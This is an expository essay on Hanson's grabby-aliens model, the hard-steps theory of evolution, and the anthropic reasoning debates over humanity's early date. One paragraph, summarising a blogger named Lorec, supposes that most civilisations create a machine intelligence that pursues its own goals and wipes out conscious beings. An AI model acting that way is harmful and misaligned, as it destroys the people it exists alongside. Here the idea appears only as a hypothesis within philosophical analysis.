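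Humanity is near the start of the list even in the first row, which excludes every planet that lasts longer than the Sun. This is because hard steps make late arrivals more likely than early ones. On a planet that stays habitable for 10 Gyr, half of the successes with six hard steps come after the planet is 8.9 Gyr old, and only about 1% come by 4.6 Gyr.

The last row relies on the much stronger assumption that the steps stay hard for trillions of years. If each of six steps takes 50 Gyr on average, they are hard on Earth but not on a planet that lasts 1,000 Gyr, where a civilisation would typically appear after about 300 Gyr. The power law then exaggerates how late civilisations arrive, but 300 Gyr is still more than 20 times the present age of the universe.

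Assuming that larger stars are better hosts for life does little to change how early humanity looks. Humanity would stop looking early only if small stars were almost completely uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues doubt that they are, because the usual objections to red dwarfs assume that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where flares and a permanent night side would matter much less. Hanson and colleagues instead explain humanity's earliness by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones.

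### Why the calm era does not help

Hanson and colleagues already allow for early supernovae and gamma-ray bursts in their model, so these explosions do not explain humanity's date. Star formation peaked about 4 Gyr after the Big Bang, but the formation of suitable stars in their model peaks at 12 Gyr. This delay represents the effect of the early explosions, and in effect treats most early stars as unfit for life.

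Humanity still looks early, and the delay makes it look earlier, because early violence removes civilisations that would have come before ours but none that will come after it. If every civilisation appeared 4.6 Gyr after its star formed, today's rank would be the share of suitable stars that formed before the Sun. With the middle of Hanson and colleagues' three rates of decline, that share is about 67% if star formation peaks at 4 Gyr and about 20% if it peaks at 12 Gyr.

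A peak at 12 Gyr is probably too late, since explosions rarely sterilised planets and life recovers from mass extinctions. Hanson and colleagues also tried peaks at 4 and 8 Gyr and found that they reduce the puzzle only modestly. Annis's idea can therefore help explain why humanity has no known predecessors, but not why it comes before so many possible successors.

Under the hard-steps law, most civilisations that exist today should also orbit stars older than the Sun, so Earth does not fit the law well. With six hard steps, the chance per year of producing a civilisation grows as the fifth power of a planet's age, so a planet twice as old as Earth is 32 times as likely to produce one now. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if there are more than four hard steps and some planets stay habitable for more than about 20 Gyr, less than about 10% of the stars that host today's civilisations would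 be as young as the Sun.

There may have been fewer steps, or life may have completed some of them on an older planet and then travelled to Earth. Few planets may stay habitable much longer than ours, which would also make humanity look less early against the future.

### If evolution had no hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright reject the reasoning behind the law. Carter had ruled out fast evolution because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues suggest it was delayed because, for most of Earth's history, the environment did not allow the later steps.

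The main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 Gyr ago, and the amount settled near its present level only about 400 Myr ago. Judging by the air at the highest settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen to live anywhere permanently. Fires need about 88% to burn in the open. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals also needed some oxygen, so they could not have appeared in the first half of Earth's history.

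Supporters of hard steps point out that some transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that happening only once does not show that a transition was improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space, or later lineages may have died out and left no trace.

Plastids, the structures that plants and algae use for photosynthesis, are one example. Many biologists thought that complex cells had acquired them directly from bacteria only once, more than 1 Gyr ago. Then researchers found that an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* had acquired its own equivalent only 90–140 Myr ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know about them.

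Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They accept that the rise of oxygen may have been unlikely, which would make it a geological hard step, and the *T*^*n* law would still hold. Their account also leaves a coincidence. Oxygen took about 4 Gyr to reach modern levels, on a planet that will be habitable for about 5.6 Gyr in total. Nobody knows why it took a little less than the planet's habitable lifetime instead of, say, a tenth of it.

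If there were no hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage. A planet that lasts 1,000 Gyr would produce its first civilisation at about the same age as one that lasts 6 Gyr, once its air had enough oxygen. Humanity's rank would then depend mainly on when planets form, as in the simple case above, which gave 20% to 67%. It could be as low as 8% if most of the remaining gas around galaxies eventually forms stars, as Behroozi and Peeples supposed. Humanity might still be somewhat early, but not early enough to need a special explanation.

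A single hard step is enough to undo this conclusion. Suppose that oxygen delays intelligence for 4 Gyr and one hard step follows. A planet that stays habitable for 5.4 Gyr has 1.4 Gyr left for that step, while a planet that lasts twice as long has 6.8 Gyr. Doubling the lifetime therefore makes success about five times as likely. Without the delay, it would make success only twice as likely. Planets where oxygen takes 20 Gyr to build up could produce civilisations only around small stars, and only in the future.

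Telescopes may eventually test the hard-steps idea. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, such atmospheres should be rare. This test will probably need later telescopes, since Hinkley and Sing (2026), in *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope*, think it very unlikely that JWST will find conclusive signs of life.

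If intelligent life can evolve without hard steps, it is harder to explain why we see no other civilisations in the Galaxy. Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Lineweaver estimates that the average Earth-like planet is 1.8 Gyr older than ours, so many planets in the Milky Way should have produced civilisations more than 1 Gyr ago. That is at least ten times as long as a civilisation would need to cross the Galaxy.

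## Expanding civilisations as a deadline for later ones

Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations will prevent the many later ones we would otherwise expect. In their scenario, a few of the earliest civilisations spread from galaxy to galaxy and settle everything they reach, leaving no empty planets where new ones could evolve. Any new civilisation must therefore arise before the universe fills up. If that takes only a few billion more years, the long lives of red dwarfs hardly matter, and 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang is an ordinary date for a civilisation like ours.

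The economist Robin Hanson calls the expanders "grabby". In the model they all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another expander displaces them. No new civilisation like ours arises inside their territory. Elsewhere, expanders appear according to the hard-steps law, which Hanson and colleagues apply to whole galaxies instead of single planets. The chance that one has started in a given galaxy by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps and *k* sets the timescale.

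Hanson and colleagues argue that species and cultures on Earth have tended to move into free territory, and that the few civilisations that keep expanding will end up with most of the space, even if most others don't want to expand.

### How the universe fills up

To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues scatter possible starting points at random through space, with dates that follow the power law. They go through the points from earliest to latest and delete any that an earlier civilisation has already reached by its date. The remaining points are the expanding civilisations that arise in the simulation.

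Let *X* be the average number of expanders that should have reached a given place by time *t*. The chance that none has is e^(−*X*). With six hard steps, the number of expanders that have started grows as *t*^6. The region from which they could have reached that place grows only in proportion to *t*, because the expansion of space slows them. *X* therefore grows as *t*^7, which makes the deadline sharp. The table assumes that expanders hold half of the universe today.

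| Time after the Big Bang | Share of the universe that expanders hold |
|---|---|
| 7.5 Gyr | 1% |
| 10 Gyr | 7% |
| 13.8 Gyr (today) | 50% |
| 16 Gyr | 86% |
| 18 Gyr | 99% |
| 20 Gyr | 99.99% |

In this example, about 57% of all expanders that ever arise do so before today. If there were no deadline and planets stayed habitable for more than 1,000 Gyr, less than 1% of civilisations would arise before today under the same law.

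If the model is right, humanity is not early even when the whole future is counted. It looks early only if we assume the universe will stay open to new civilisations for trillions of years.

### Setting the steps and the timescale

Hanson and colleagues again take six hard steps as their middle value. A power law is less accurate for a galaxy than for a planet because a galaxy's stars form and die at different times. For planets that last more than 50 Gyr and need at least three steps, the law is usually within a factor of two of a fuller calculation, but it is less accurate if humanity is one of the first expanders.

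The timescale on which expanding civilisations appear can be estimated from our own date. This assumes that humanity has some chance of starting to expand within about 10 Myr, and that nothing distinguishes our place and time from those of other civilisations that expand. The present is then roughly a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations start expanding. If we are equally likely to hold any position in the order of those dates, the timescale is fixed to within a factor of about two.

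This estimate does not depend on whether humans ever leave the Solar System. Hanson and colleagues compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres high, when you can jump 0.5 metres on Earth. You would learn something about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

Hanson and colleagues put 13.8 Gyr into their model as a typical date, so they can't also use it to predict that date. The model is still useful because it shows that our date can be typical in a universe with hard steps and very long-lived planets, but only if there is a deadline.

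### Why we would not see them coming

The third parameter is the speed of expansion. The evidence for it is that astronomers see no sign of expanding civilisations, which at first sight suggests that there are none.

Suppose a civilisation began expanding at speed *s* a time *T* ago, at a distance *d* from us. Its light has reached us if *d* is less than *cT*, where *c* is the speed of light. But if *d* is less than *sT*, the civilisation itself would have arrived, and humans would never have evolved. We can see it and still be here only if *d* is between *sT* and *cT*. At half the speed of light, 87.5% of the starting points whose light has reached us are in that range. At 90% of the speed of light, only 27% are.

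We would also have little warning of fast expanders. If one set out from a billion light-years away at 90% of the speed of light, its light would take 1 Gyr to get here and the expanders would follow about 110 Myr later (ignoring the expansion of space). In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a very short period in which a search could succeed. He adds that a reader, Daniel Varga, had proposed the same idea on his blog in 2008.

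Averaging over all the dates at which expanders arise gives the chance that a new one sees an empty sky. With six hard steps, this chance is about (*s*/*c*)^2.6.

| Speed of expansion (speed of light = 1) | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.33 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 97% |

Astronomers could not easily overlook expanding civilisations that were in view. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the largest visible territory would typically span between 8 and 52 degrees of sky, compared with half a degree for the full Moon. Hanson and colleagues conclude that expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very unlikely, and they put the true speed above half the speed of light.

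The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that such speeds require unrealistic energy and shielding. Hanson answered, in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, that the high speed is inferred from the data, not assumed, and that these civilisations would be millions to billions of years ahead of us.

That answer assumes that visible expanders exist. The empty sky counts against slow ones by a factor of several hundred, but it is compatible with expanders being fast, hard to see or nonexistent. If Loeb is right about the engineering, the table favours the last two. Hanson and colleagues consider expanders that alter their territory too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case the empty sky would not be evidence about their speed, and astronomers might one day find the borders of their territories as long circular arcs in the sky.

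### What the model predicts

With these three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanders already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. This share barely depends on how fast they expand. Calculated with the same method as the first table, the average share held when a new expander arises is about 40% with three hard steps, 45% with six and 47% with twelve.

In the model, each expander ends up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies, and the earliest get the most. That is about one expander for every million galaxies, so it is unsurprising that nobody has settled the Milky Way.

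If our descendants also expand, they would meet another expanding civilisation in roughly 200 Myr to 2 Gyr. This range combines the middle half of outcomes from two scenarios, one with six steps (0.49 to 2.2 Gyr) and one with twelve (0.19 to 0.88 Gyr). If our descendants do not expand, the wait is about twice as long.

The model by Hanson and colleagues also estimates how many non-expanding civilisations there must be for each expanding one before we should expect others in our Galaxy. With six steps and expansion close to the speed of light, the ratio must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed here. It must exceed 10 million for us to expect one to be active now, if non-expanding civilisations last 1 Myr. If expansion is at half the speed of light, the first threshold is eight times lower.

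This makes it hard to hope both that humanity has a great future and that we will soon hear from neighbours. If one civilisation in ten goes on to expand, we are almost certainly the first in the Milky Way. If the Galaxy has had many others, then hardly any civilisations expand, and humanity's own chances of doing so are poor.

### Can a future takeover explain today's date?

Two philosophers of science have called the inference invalid. Their simpler objection is that a future takeover can't cause earlier events, so it can't explain why humans evolved when they did.

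This is true, but the argument was always that a deadline changes which dates are typical, not that it causes early arrivals. If a competition closes in March, the closing date doesn't cause your entry to arrive in February, but it does mean that no entries arrive in later years to make yours look early. The philosophers accept that Hanson and colleagues can recast the argument in terms of probability.

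Let *G* be the hypothesis that expanders fill the universe. Suppose that if *G* is true, 1,000 civilisations arise in some large region, all of them early, and that if *G* is false, the same 1,000 arise and another 99,000 follow over the next few trillion years. As in the earlier example of universes A and B, if you treat your civilisation as a random draw from all those that ever arise, its early date favours *G* by 100 to 1. If you gave *G* a 10% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), the odds become 100 to 9, and the probability rises to 92%.

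The philosophers object that this has the same form as the Doomsday argument, in which you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. You are more likely to be among the first 100 billion or so if humanity dies out soon than if trillions of people are still to come, so, according to the argument, extinction is probably nearer than you thought.

In *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, the long future has 200 trillion people. If the short one has 200 billion, being born this early favours the short future by 1,000 to 1, which raises a 5% chance of early extinction to 98%.

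#### Dieks's reply

The philosopher Dennis Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, calls the Doomsday argument formally valid but ineffective. The argument gives a rule for updating a probability, but it doesn't determine which probability to start from. If the 5% comes from what experts know about nuclear war and asteroids, it already reflects their rough knowledge of when they live, so updating it on that knowledge again counts the same evidence twice.

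In *Reasoning About the Future*, Dieks (2005) explains that if you really forgot the date, your confidence in a long future should rise sharply, because a long future contains many more times at which you might be living. Learning the date again would undo that rise. In the example, forgetting the date raises the odds on a long future from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Remembering it returns them to 19:1, so the chance of early extinction is again 5%.

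The same treatment works on expanding civilisations. It matters what the 10% for *G* already includes.

| What the 10% includes | Probability of *G* for someone who doesn't know the date | Probability of *G* once the date is known |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the date | 10% | 92% |
| Everything, including the date | 0.1% | 10% |

Hanson and colleagues' argument depends on the top row, which requires imagining someone who knows physics, the lifetimes of stars and which planets are habitable, but not whether the universe is 14 or 14,000 Gyr old. The philosophers point out that nobody is in that position, and that it is hard to say what such a person should believe about *G*.

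#### Does the objection succeed?

Evidence we already have, such as the date, can support a new hypothesis as long as nobody has already counted it. Astronomers had known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and the drift still counted as strong evidence for the theory.

It isn't obvious that anyone has taken the age of the universe into account. People who ask whether a probe could cross the space between galaxies, or whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves, think mostly about engines and politics. Their 10% estimate therefore seems to correspond to the top row of the table.

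But rival theories of gravity predict different orbits for Mercury, whereas both hypotheses about expanders predict that civilisations exist 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang (a thousand of them in the example). The date favours *G* only if you treat your civilisation as a random draw from a list that includes the later ones. Dieks's forgetful person would not start by giving *G* a probability of 10%, because there are 100 times as many civilisations to belong to if *G* is false. This extra weight for futures with more civilisations has the same effect here as the self-indication assumption (SIA), although Dieks says that it follows without SIA.

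"Invalid" therefore seems too strong to me. The argument is valid for someone who reasons from a random draw and gives no extra weight to populous futures. Such a person should also accept the Doomsday argument, which many people would take as a reason to reconsider those assumptions.

The choice of what to draw from weakens the argument more. The philosophers note that if you leave open whether you belong to an expanding civilisation, being early becomes evidence against *G*. With Olum's figure of 10^19 people in a settled galaxy and the model's smallest territory of 10^5 galaxies, one expander has 10^24 members. Even with 1,000 civilisations of 10^10 people for every expander, only about one person in 10^11 lives in a civilisation like ours. If *G* is false and every civilisation stays small, 1 person in 100 lives in an early one. Counting people instead of civilisations therefore changes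 the odds from 100 to 1 for a takeover to a billion to 1 against it.

### Why an individual would still be early

In *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, the blogger Lorec applies this point to individuals. If expanding civilisations fill the universe and their members are as conscious as we are, the deadline might explain why a new civilisation finds itself at 13.8 Gyr. But Lorec argues that it does not explain why Lorec is alive now instead of much later, when nearly everybody lives.

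One could reply that Lorec is a random draw only from humans, or only from members of young civilisations. Lorec asks why the group should be limited in that way. Limiting it to *Homo sapiens* excludes Neanderthals, and widening it to include them leaves no obvious place to stop before it also includes members of expanding civilisations.

Aaronson noticed the same gap. He says Hanson treats it as a brute fact that our experience is human-like and comes from before the takeover, and explains everything else from there. Ćirković's explanation of why humanity lives during a phase transition had this gap too. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, likewise offers an anthropic argument against the expansion hypothesis.

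Lorec's own solution is that the later universe contains no conscious beings. On this view, most civilisations accidentally create a machine intelligence that pursues its own goals, wipes out conscious beings and hoards the available energy, so people nearly always find themselves in young civilisations. The expansion model allows this, because expanders only have to stop new civilisations from arising, and unconscious machines could do that just as well. Lorec's objection therefore applies only if the expanders are conscious, and a defender of the deadline can avoid it by making the bleak assumption that they are not.

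Some commenters on Lorec's post reject the puzzle altogether. One argues that you are your parents' child and could not have been born in another era, so your time of birth was never a random draw. But if that is right, humanity's date needs no special explanation either, which removes the main support for the deadline as well as the objection to it.

### How much has to be true

Even a large factor in favour of *G* can leave it unlikely to be true if its initial probability was extremely low. The philosophers think it may have been, because the full hypothesis holds only if expanders are fast, lasting, visible and hostile to newcomers, and arise according to a power law.

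But a deadline doesn't require two of the five. Expanders don't have to be visible, since visibility matters only for estimating their speed. A simpler model shows that the power law is also unnecessary. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) gave every galaxy the same constant chance per year of starting an expansion after a chosen date. The share of the universe that expanders hold today is then 1 − e^(−*K*λ), where λ is that chance and *K* depends on the speed and the starting date.

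Kipping used two starting dates. The cautious one, 7.3 Gyr after the Big Bang, is when the oldest well-dated rocky planets formed plus the 4.5 Gyr that Earth took to produce a civilisation. The other, 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, allows for planets that formed very early or where life evolved faster.

| Speed of expansion | Earliest start | Galaxies per expansion, if half the universe is full today |
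|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the speed of light | 7.3 Gyr | 240,000 |
| A tenth of the speed of light | 4.5 Gyr | 1 million |
| Close to the speed of light | 4.5 Gyr | 1 billion |

If expanding civilisations appear ten times as often, the universe goes from half full to 99.9% full. Expansion can therefore be extremely rare and still leave little room for newcomers. To prevent this, self-destruction, caution and lack of interest would have to stop almost every civilisation in at least hundreds of thousands of galaxies from expanding.

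Nobody has shown that travel between galaxies is possible, and if it isn't, there is no deadline, however many civilisations try to expand. The philosophers also question whether expanders would shut out newcomers. An expander that wants to keep growing after it meets others may do better by sharing space than by fighting for it, and may keep its territory inconspicuous to avoid seeming hostile or attracting rivals. If it also tolerates new civilisations, they could keep arising inside its borders. This is speculative, as the philosophers admit, but no more so than the assumption that every expander keeps its territory to itself.

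### Past violence and a future deadline

Past cosmic explosions might explain why civilisations did not arise sooner, while a deadline set by expanding civilisations might explain why ours is not one of the many that would otherwise arise later.

If intelligence evolves through several hard steps, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are little needed to explain why civilisations were rarer in the past. With six steps, only one in 64 of the expanding civilisations expected by today would have started in the first half of cosmic history. Hanson and colleagues remark that researchers who credit explosions with making civilisations more common now do not seem to have noticed that the hard-steps power law has much the same effect by itself. The same power law makes it very puzzling that we did not arise much later, so the deadline set by expanding civilisations would explain much more.

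If evolution has no hard steps, the silence of the Galaxy is a larger puzzle than humanity's earliness, and frequent disasters are one possible explanation for the silence. Humanity would be at most somewhat early compared with future civilisations, so a deadline is hardly needed to explain its timing. Expanding civilisations might still fill the universe, as they do in Kipping's model.

The two ideas are compatible, and Ćirković's account of the phase transition already combines them within the Galaxy. On the scale of the universe, the deadline would also come soon after a sudden end to the violence. If disasters held most galaxies back and then faded at about the same time, expanders would start closer together in time, much as they do with more hard steps. In the model, going from six steps to twelve gives each expander fewer galaxies and cuts the typical wait before two of them meet by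 more than half.

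## How the rule for counting observers changes the answer

Hanson and colleagues treat our civilisation as a random draw from all those that have not yet expanded, a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Other researchers started from nearly the same facts: we exist 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang and see no expanding civilisations. They reached different answers by using the self-indication assumption (SIA), or by asking how to act instead of what to believe.

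### As many civilisations as the empty sky allows

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) applies the self-indication assumption (SIA) to a model much like that of Hanson and colleagues. The main unknown is α, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear.

1. If expanders are common, civilisations at our stage should be common too, because every expander was once at that stage. SIA therefore gives each value of α a weight proportional to α.
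2. If expanders are too common, they have already taken the places where a civilisation like ours could arise. The chance that a given place is still free today is e^(−α*v*³*s*). Here *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and *s* measures how much space and time an expander could have started in for its light to have reached us by now.

The combined weight, α × e^(−α*v*³*s*), is greatest when α*v*³*s* = 1. At that rate, one expander on average should have reached any given place by now.

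Olson started by giving every order of magnitude of α the same probability. SIA narrows the range to about three orders of magnitude, however wide it was at the start. The table converts the average rates into numbers for a volume the size of the observable universe.

| Speed of expansion (speed of light = 1) | Expanders starting per Gyr, at the peak | Chance that at least one is visible | Average number visible |
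|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 330,000 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 650 | 49% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 450 | 27% | 0.4 |

These figures take into account that nobody has settled our Galaxy, but not that the rest of the sky appears empty. If a complete search found no expanders, the average rate would fall to about 330 per Gyr at every speed. Expanders would then hold about 42% of the universe today if they travel at 90% of the speed of light, and 11% if they travel at half the speed of light. Olson's formula implies that they would still eventually fill about 99% of the universe at the higher speed and 95% at the lower one.

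Under SIA, the answer hardly depends on how many civilisations will arise in the distant future, which is a great advantage over SSA. Olson nevertheless considers SIA the weakest part of the argument, because it turns near-total ignorance about α into a fairly precise estimate using little more than the fact that we exist.

### Lower odds for our own expansion

Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, treated the rate at which expanding civilisations appear as the product of the rate at which civilisations like ours appear and the chance *q* that one of them goes on to expand. Many civilisations like ours can exist in an unfilled universe only if few of them expand or they expand slowly. SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and that of each speed *v* by *v*³.

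Suppose you think it equally likely that one civilisation in ten expands and that one in 1,000 does. Under SIA, one in 1,000 becomes 100 times as likely as one in ten. Similarly, if you think expansion speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely, SIA makes you 99.9% sure of the lower speed.

A search of the sky that finds nothing can undo the change in the estimated speed, but not the change in *q*. Slow expanders should be visible in large numbers, so finding none is evidence against them. If astronomers had searched 30% of the sky thoroughly and found nothing, the probability of the lower speed would drop from 99.9% to 73%. A complete search that found nothing would return it to 50%.

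Although SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, its result for *q* makes any danger that all young civilisations face look more likely. Olson and Ord point out that *q* could also be low for harmless reasons, such as a lack of interest in expanding.

### A sudden calm

How violent the universe was in the past matters under both rules, but in different ways. Under SSA, Olson notes, a more hostile early universe raises the estimated number of expanders. If civilisations could not arise until recently, we arose closer to the earliest possible date, which makes a deadline in the near future more likely, much as in the Doomsday argument.

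Under SIA, a violent past doesn't change the chance of seeing an expander from the table above, but it raises the estimated rate at which expanders start. SIA also makes a violent past more probable. In Olson's model, the weight of a history is proportional to today's rate of new civilisations divided by *s*. If civilisations were rare until recently, *s* is small because few expanders have had time to reach us. A great many civilisations like ours could then exist today without the universe already being full.

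SIA can strongly favour histories in which civilisations became possible only recently. In Olson's smooth history, *s* is 1,268, in units of cubic billions of light-years times Gyr. If civilisations had been impossible everywhere until 1 Gyr ago and then appeared at a steady rate, *s* would be only about 1, so SIA would favour that history over Olson's by roughly 1,000 to 1. If the change had come 100 Myr ago, as in the strictest version of Annis's phase transition, SIA would favour it by more than 10 million to 1.

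That strongly supports Annis only if a sudden change across the whole universe was already plausible. It probably was not, since galaxies calmed down at very different times. The boost is smaller for a more modest delay. In one simulation of how expanders spread, a history in which habitable planets formed about 2 Gyr later than usually assumed, and civilisations took longer to evolve, received 7.5 times the weight of the standard history.

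### When SIA barely moves the average

SIA does not always imply far more civilisations than people already expected. Let *p* be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation, and suppose that your uncertainty about *p* has mean *μ* and variance *σ*². SIA weights each possible value of *p* by *p* itself, which multiplies the mean by

1 + *σ*²/*μ*²

If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of only 4/3. The factor is the same if the values run from 0 to one in a trillion, because it depends only on their relative spread.

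*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) provides estimates for a more realistic example. It uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets where life arises, but gives each factor a range that reflects scientific uncertainty instead of a single guess. Applying SIA to these estimates raises the mean chance that a suitable planet produces a civilisation from roughly 7% to 50%.

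The expected number of civilisations rises only modestly because it was already high. About half of the original probability was on life arising almost everywhere, and that half dominates the average. The other half was on life being rare, often extraordinarily rare. SIA nearly eliminates that half, so the probability that we are alone can fall drastically even though the average changes little.

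SIA changes the average greatly when abundant life starts out as very unlikely. Suppose that on one theory one planet in a trillion has a civilisation, that on another every planet does, and that you initially consider the first theory a trillion times as likely. SIA makes the two equally likely, which multiplies the average by about 250 billion.

The empty sky also increases SIA's effect on the average, because it rules out the highest values of *p*. If *p* is equally likely to fall in each of the 100 orders of magnitude below the highest remaining value, SIA multiplies the average by about 115.

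### Cook's comparison

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a 2022 report by Tristan Cook, applies several rules to the same model and the same evidence. Cook varied eight quantities:

- the number of hard steps, with a median of 0, 1 or 3 in an optimistic, a balanced and a pessimistic version
- the average time that a hard step takes, from 1 Gyr to 10^20 Gyr
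- the total time for the easier steps, from 0.1 to 4.5 Gyr
- the chance that a planet meets any one-off requirements, such as unusual geology
- the longest time that any planet stays habitable, from 5 to 20,000 Gyr, with a median of about 10 Gyr
- how suitable planets in the early universe were for advanced life, from one ten-billionth of today's level to nearly the same
- the share of civilisations that expand, which is at least 1%
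- the speed of expansion, with a median of half the speed of light

Cook chose the balanced version to agree roughly with Sandberg and colleagues. It gives a median of about one civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe.

The evidence is that our civilisation appeared 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 Gyr and has about 1 Gyr left, and that we see no expanders. SIA weights each possible universe in proportion to the number of civilisations that fit this description, while SSA uses the fraction of the reference class that fits it.

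| Rule | Alone, optimistic version | Alone, balanced version | Alone, pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, observers in civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The starting assumptions hardly matter under SIA. They matter somewhat under SSA, but the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is above one half in every version.

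SSA does not give a universe more weight for having more civilisations like ours, so the main evidence is the empty sky. In the balanced version, 26% of the starting probability is on universes already filled with light from expanders, and seeing none rules those out. Humanity's early date could still have favoured expanders, since they set a deadline for new civilisations to appear. But the model can explain our date more simply, because it is also typical if few planets stay habitable much longer than Earth.

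Cook also searched a million random universes for the one in which civilisations like ours are both common and typical. It has five hard steps, averaging 75 Gyr each, and no habitable planets around red dwarfs. Civilisations can arise only from about 8 Gyr after the Big Bang, so a long hostile era fits the evidence well. Only 2.5% of civilisations expand, yet expanders already hold about 22% of the universe. Nearly all of them start between 10 and 18 Gyr after the Big Bang, which places us near the middle of that period.

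### Hanson's reply

The 85% probability that we are alone contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who used the same reference class and concluded that expanders are on the way. Cook attributes part of the disagreement to Hanson and colleagues changing their reference class within their argument. When they estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, they compare us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as Earth. When they argue that we are early, they compare us with civilisations on planets of all lifetimes.

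Cook argues that the case for a deadline weakens whether we count only observers on planets that last about 5 Gyr or observers on planets of every lifetime, provided we apply the choice consistently. If we count only the 5 Gyr planets, three to eight hard steps fit the evidence well, but humanity is no longer especially early, because such planets will stop producing civilisations within about 50 Gyr, after star formation ends. If we count planets of every lifetime and some last very long, the evidence favours a single hard step.

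Suppose that half of all planets last 5 Gyr and half last 100 Gyr, and that there is no deadline. With *n* hard steps, a long-lived planet is 20^*n* times as likely to produce a civilisation. The chance that a random civilisation comes from a short-lived planet is about 1 in 21 with one step, 1 in 8,000 with three and 1 in 64 million with six. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is therefore strong evidence against many hard steps.

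Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022) that this only restates the original claim, which is that our early date requires few hard steps, short-lived planets or a deadline. He also objects that Cook's starting assumptions favour both few steps and short lifetimes, although the median lifetime of planets is about 5,000 Gyr.

Cook tried a version in which the longest habitable lifetime had a median of 500 Gyr. The probability of being alone fell to 58%, but the model still moved sharply towards short lifetimes, with the probability that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 Gyr rising from 0.3% to 55%. Hanson answers that most of the remaining probability was on universes with too few expanders to create a deadline, so we can infer little from the result about universes that have one.

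In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the report, Cook conceded that its assumptions about hard steps had been naive, because they ignored biological reasons to expect several. Cook still thought that a deadline explains too little. If planets became habitable 5 Gyr after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 Gyr, a long-lived planet has 15 Gyr to produce a civilisation, three times as long as a planet like Earth. With six hard steps, it is still 3^6, or 729, times as likely to produce one. In one of Cook's examples, a universe with a deadline explained our situation about 10,000 times less well than one with shorter-lived planets and almost no expanders.

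Cook's objection is strong against the claim that a deadline makes humanity typical in every respect, because a deadline could make our date typical and still leave our short-lived planet unusual. How much this matters depends on whether planets of red dwarfs are habitable. Hanson's 5,000 Gyr is how long planets last, and does not show that life can evolve on them. If red dwarf planets are habitable, short lifetimes cannot explain why we appear early, and Cook agrees that SSA then favours expanders. In a version where some planets last at least 30 Gyr, the probability that we are alone was 59%, or 40% if the evidence is only that no expander has reached us. Under SIA we are almost certainly not alone, whether or not red dwarf planets are habitable.

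### Acting instead of believing

Cook prefers to set probabilities aside and ask which possibilities should guide our decisions. One version of this approach is Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. In a large enough universe, exact copies of you face the same choice and will all choose as you do, so you are in effect deciding for all of them.

Take the roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe and three views of how often civilisations arise.

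| One civilisation per | Civilisations in the observable universe | Does it fit an unsettled Galaxy? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 stars | 10^12 | No, at least one would almost certainly have come |
| 10^20 stars | 100 | Yes |
| 10^30 stars | 1 in 100 million, on average | Yes |

Across a much larger region, there are 10^10 times as many copies of you if civilisations arise once per 10^20 stars as if they arise once per 10^30. If you care about total consequences, your choice matters 10^10 times as much in the more crowded universe, so you should act as if you lived there even if you consider the two equally likely. The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the same choice by making you believe the crowded universe is more likely. Lukas Finnveden reached this conclusion in 2019, and Cook's model reproduces it.

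In one simulation based on this reasoning, expanders travel at 80% of the speed of light. Combining the decision weights with the fact that nobody has settled our Galaxy gives a median chance of 3.9 × 10^−17 that an Earth-like planet produces an expander. About 1.7 × 10^16 such planets were close enough and old enough for their expanders to have reached us. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 0.7 expanders, which matches the median from Olson's formula.

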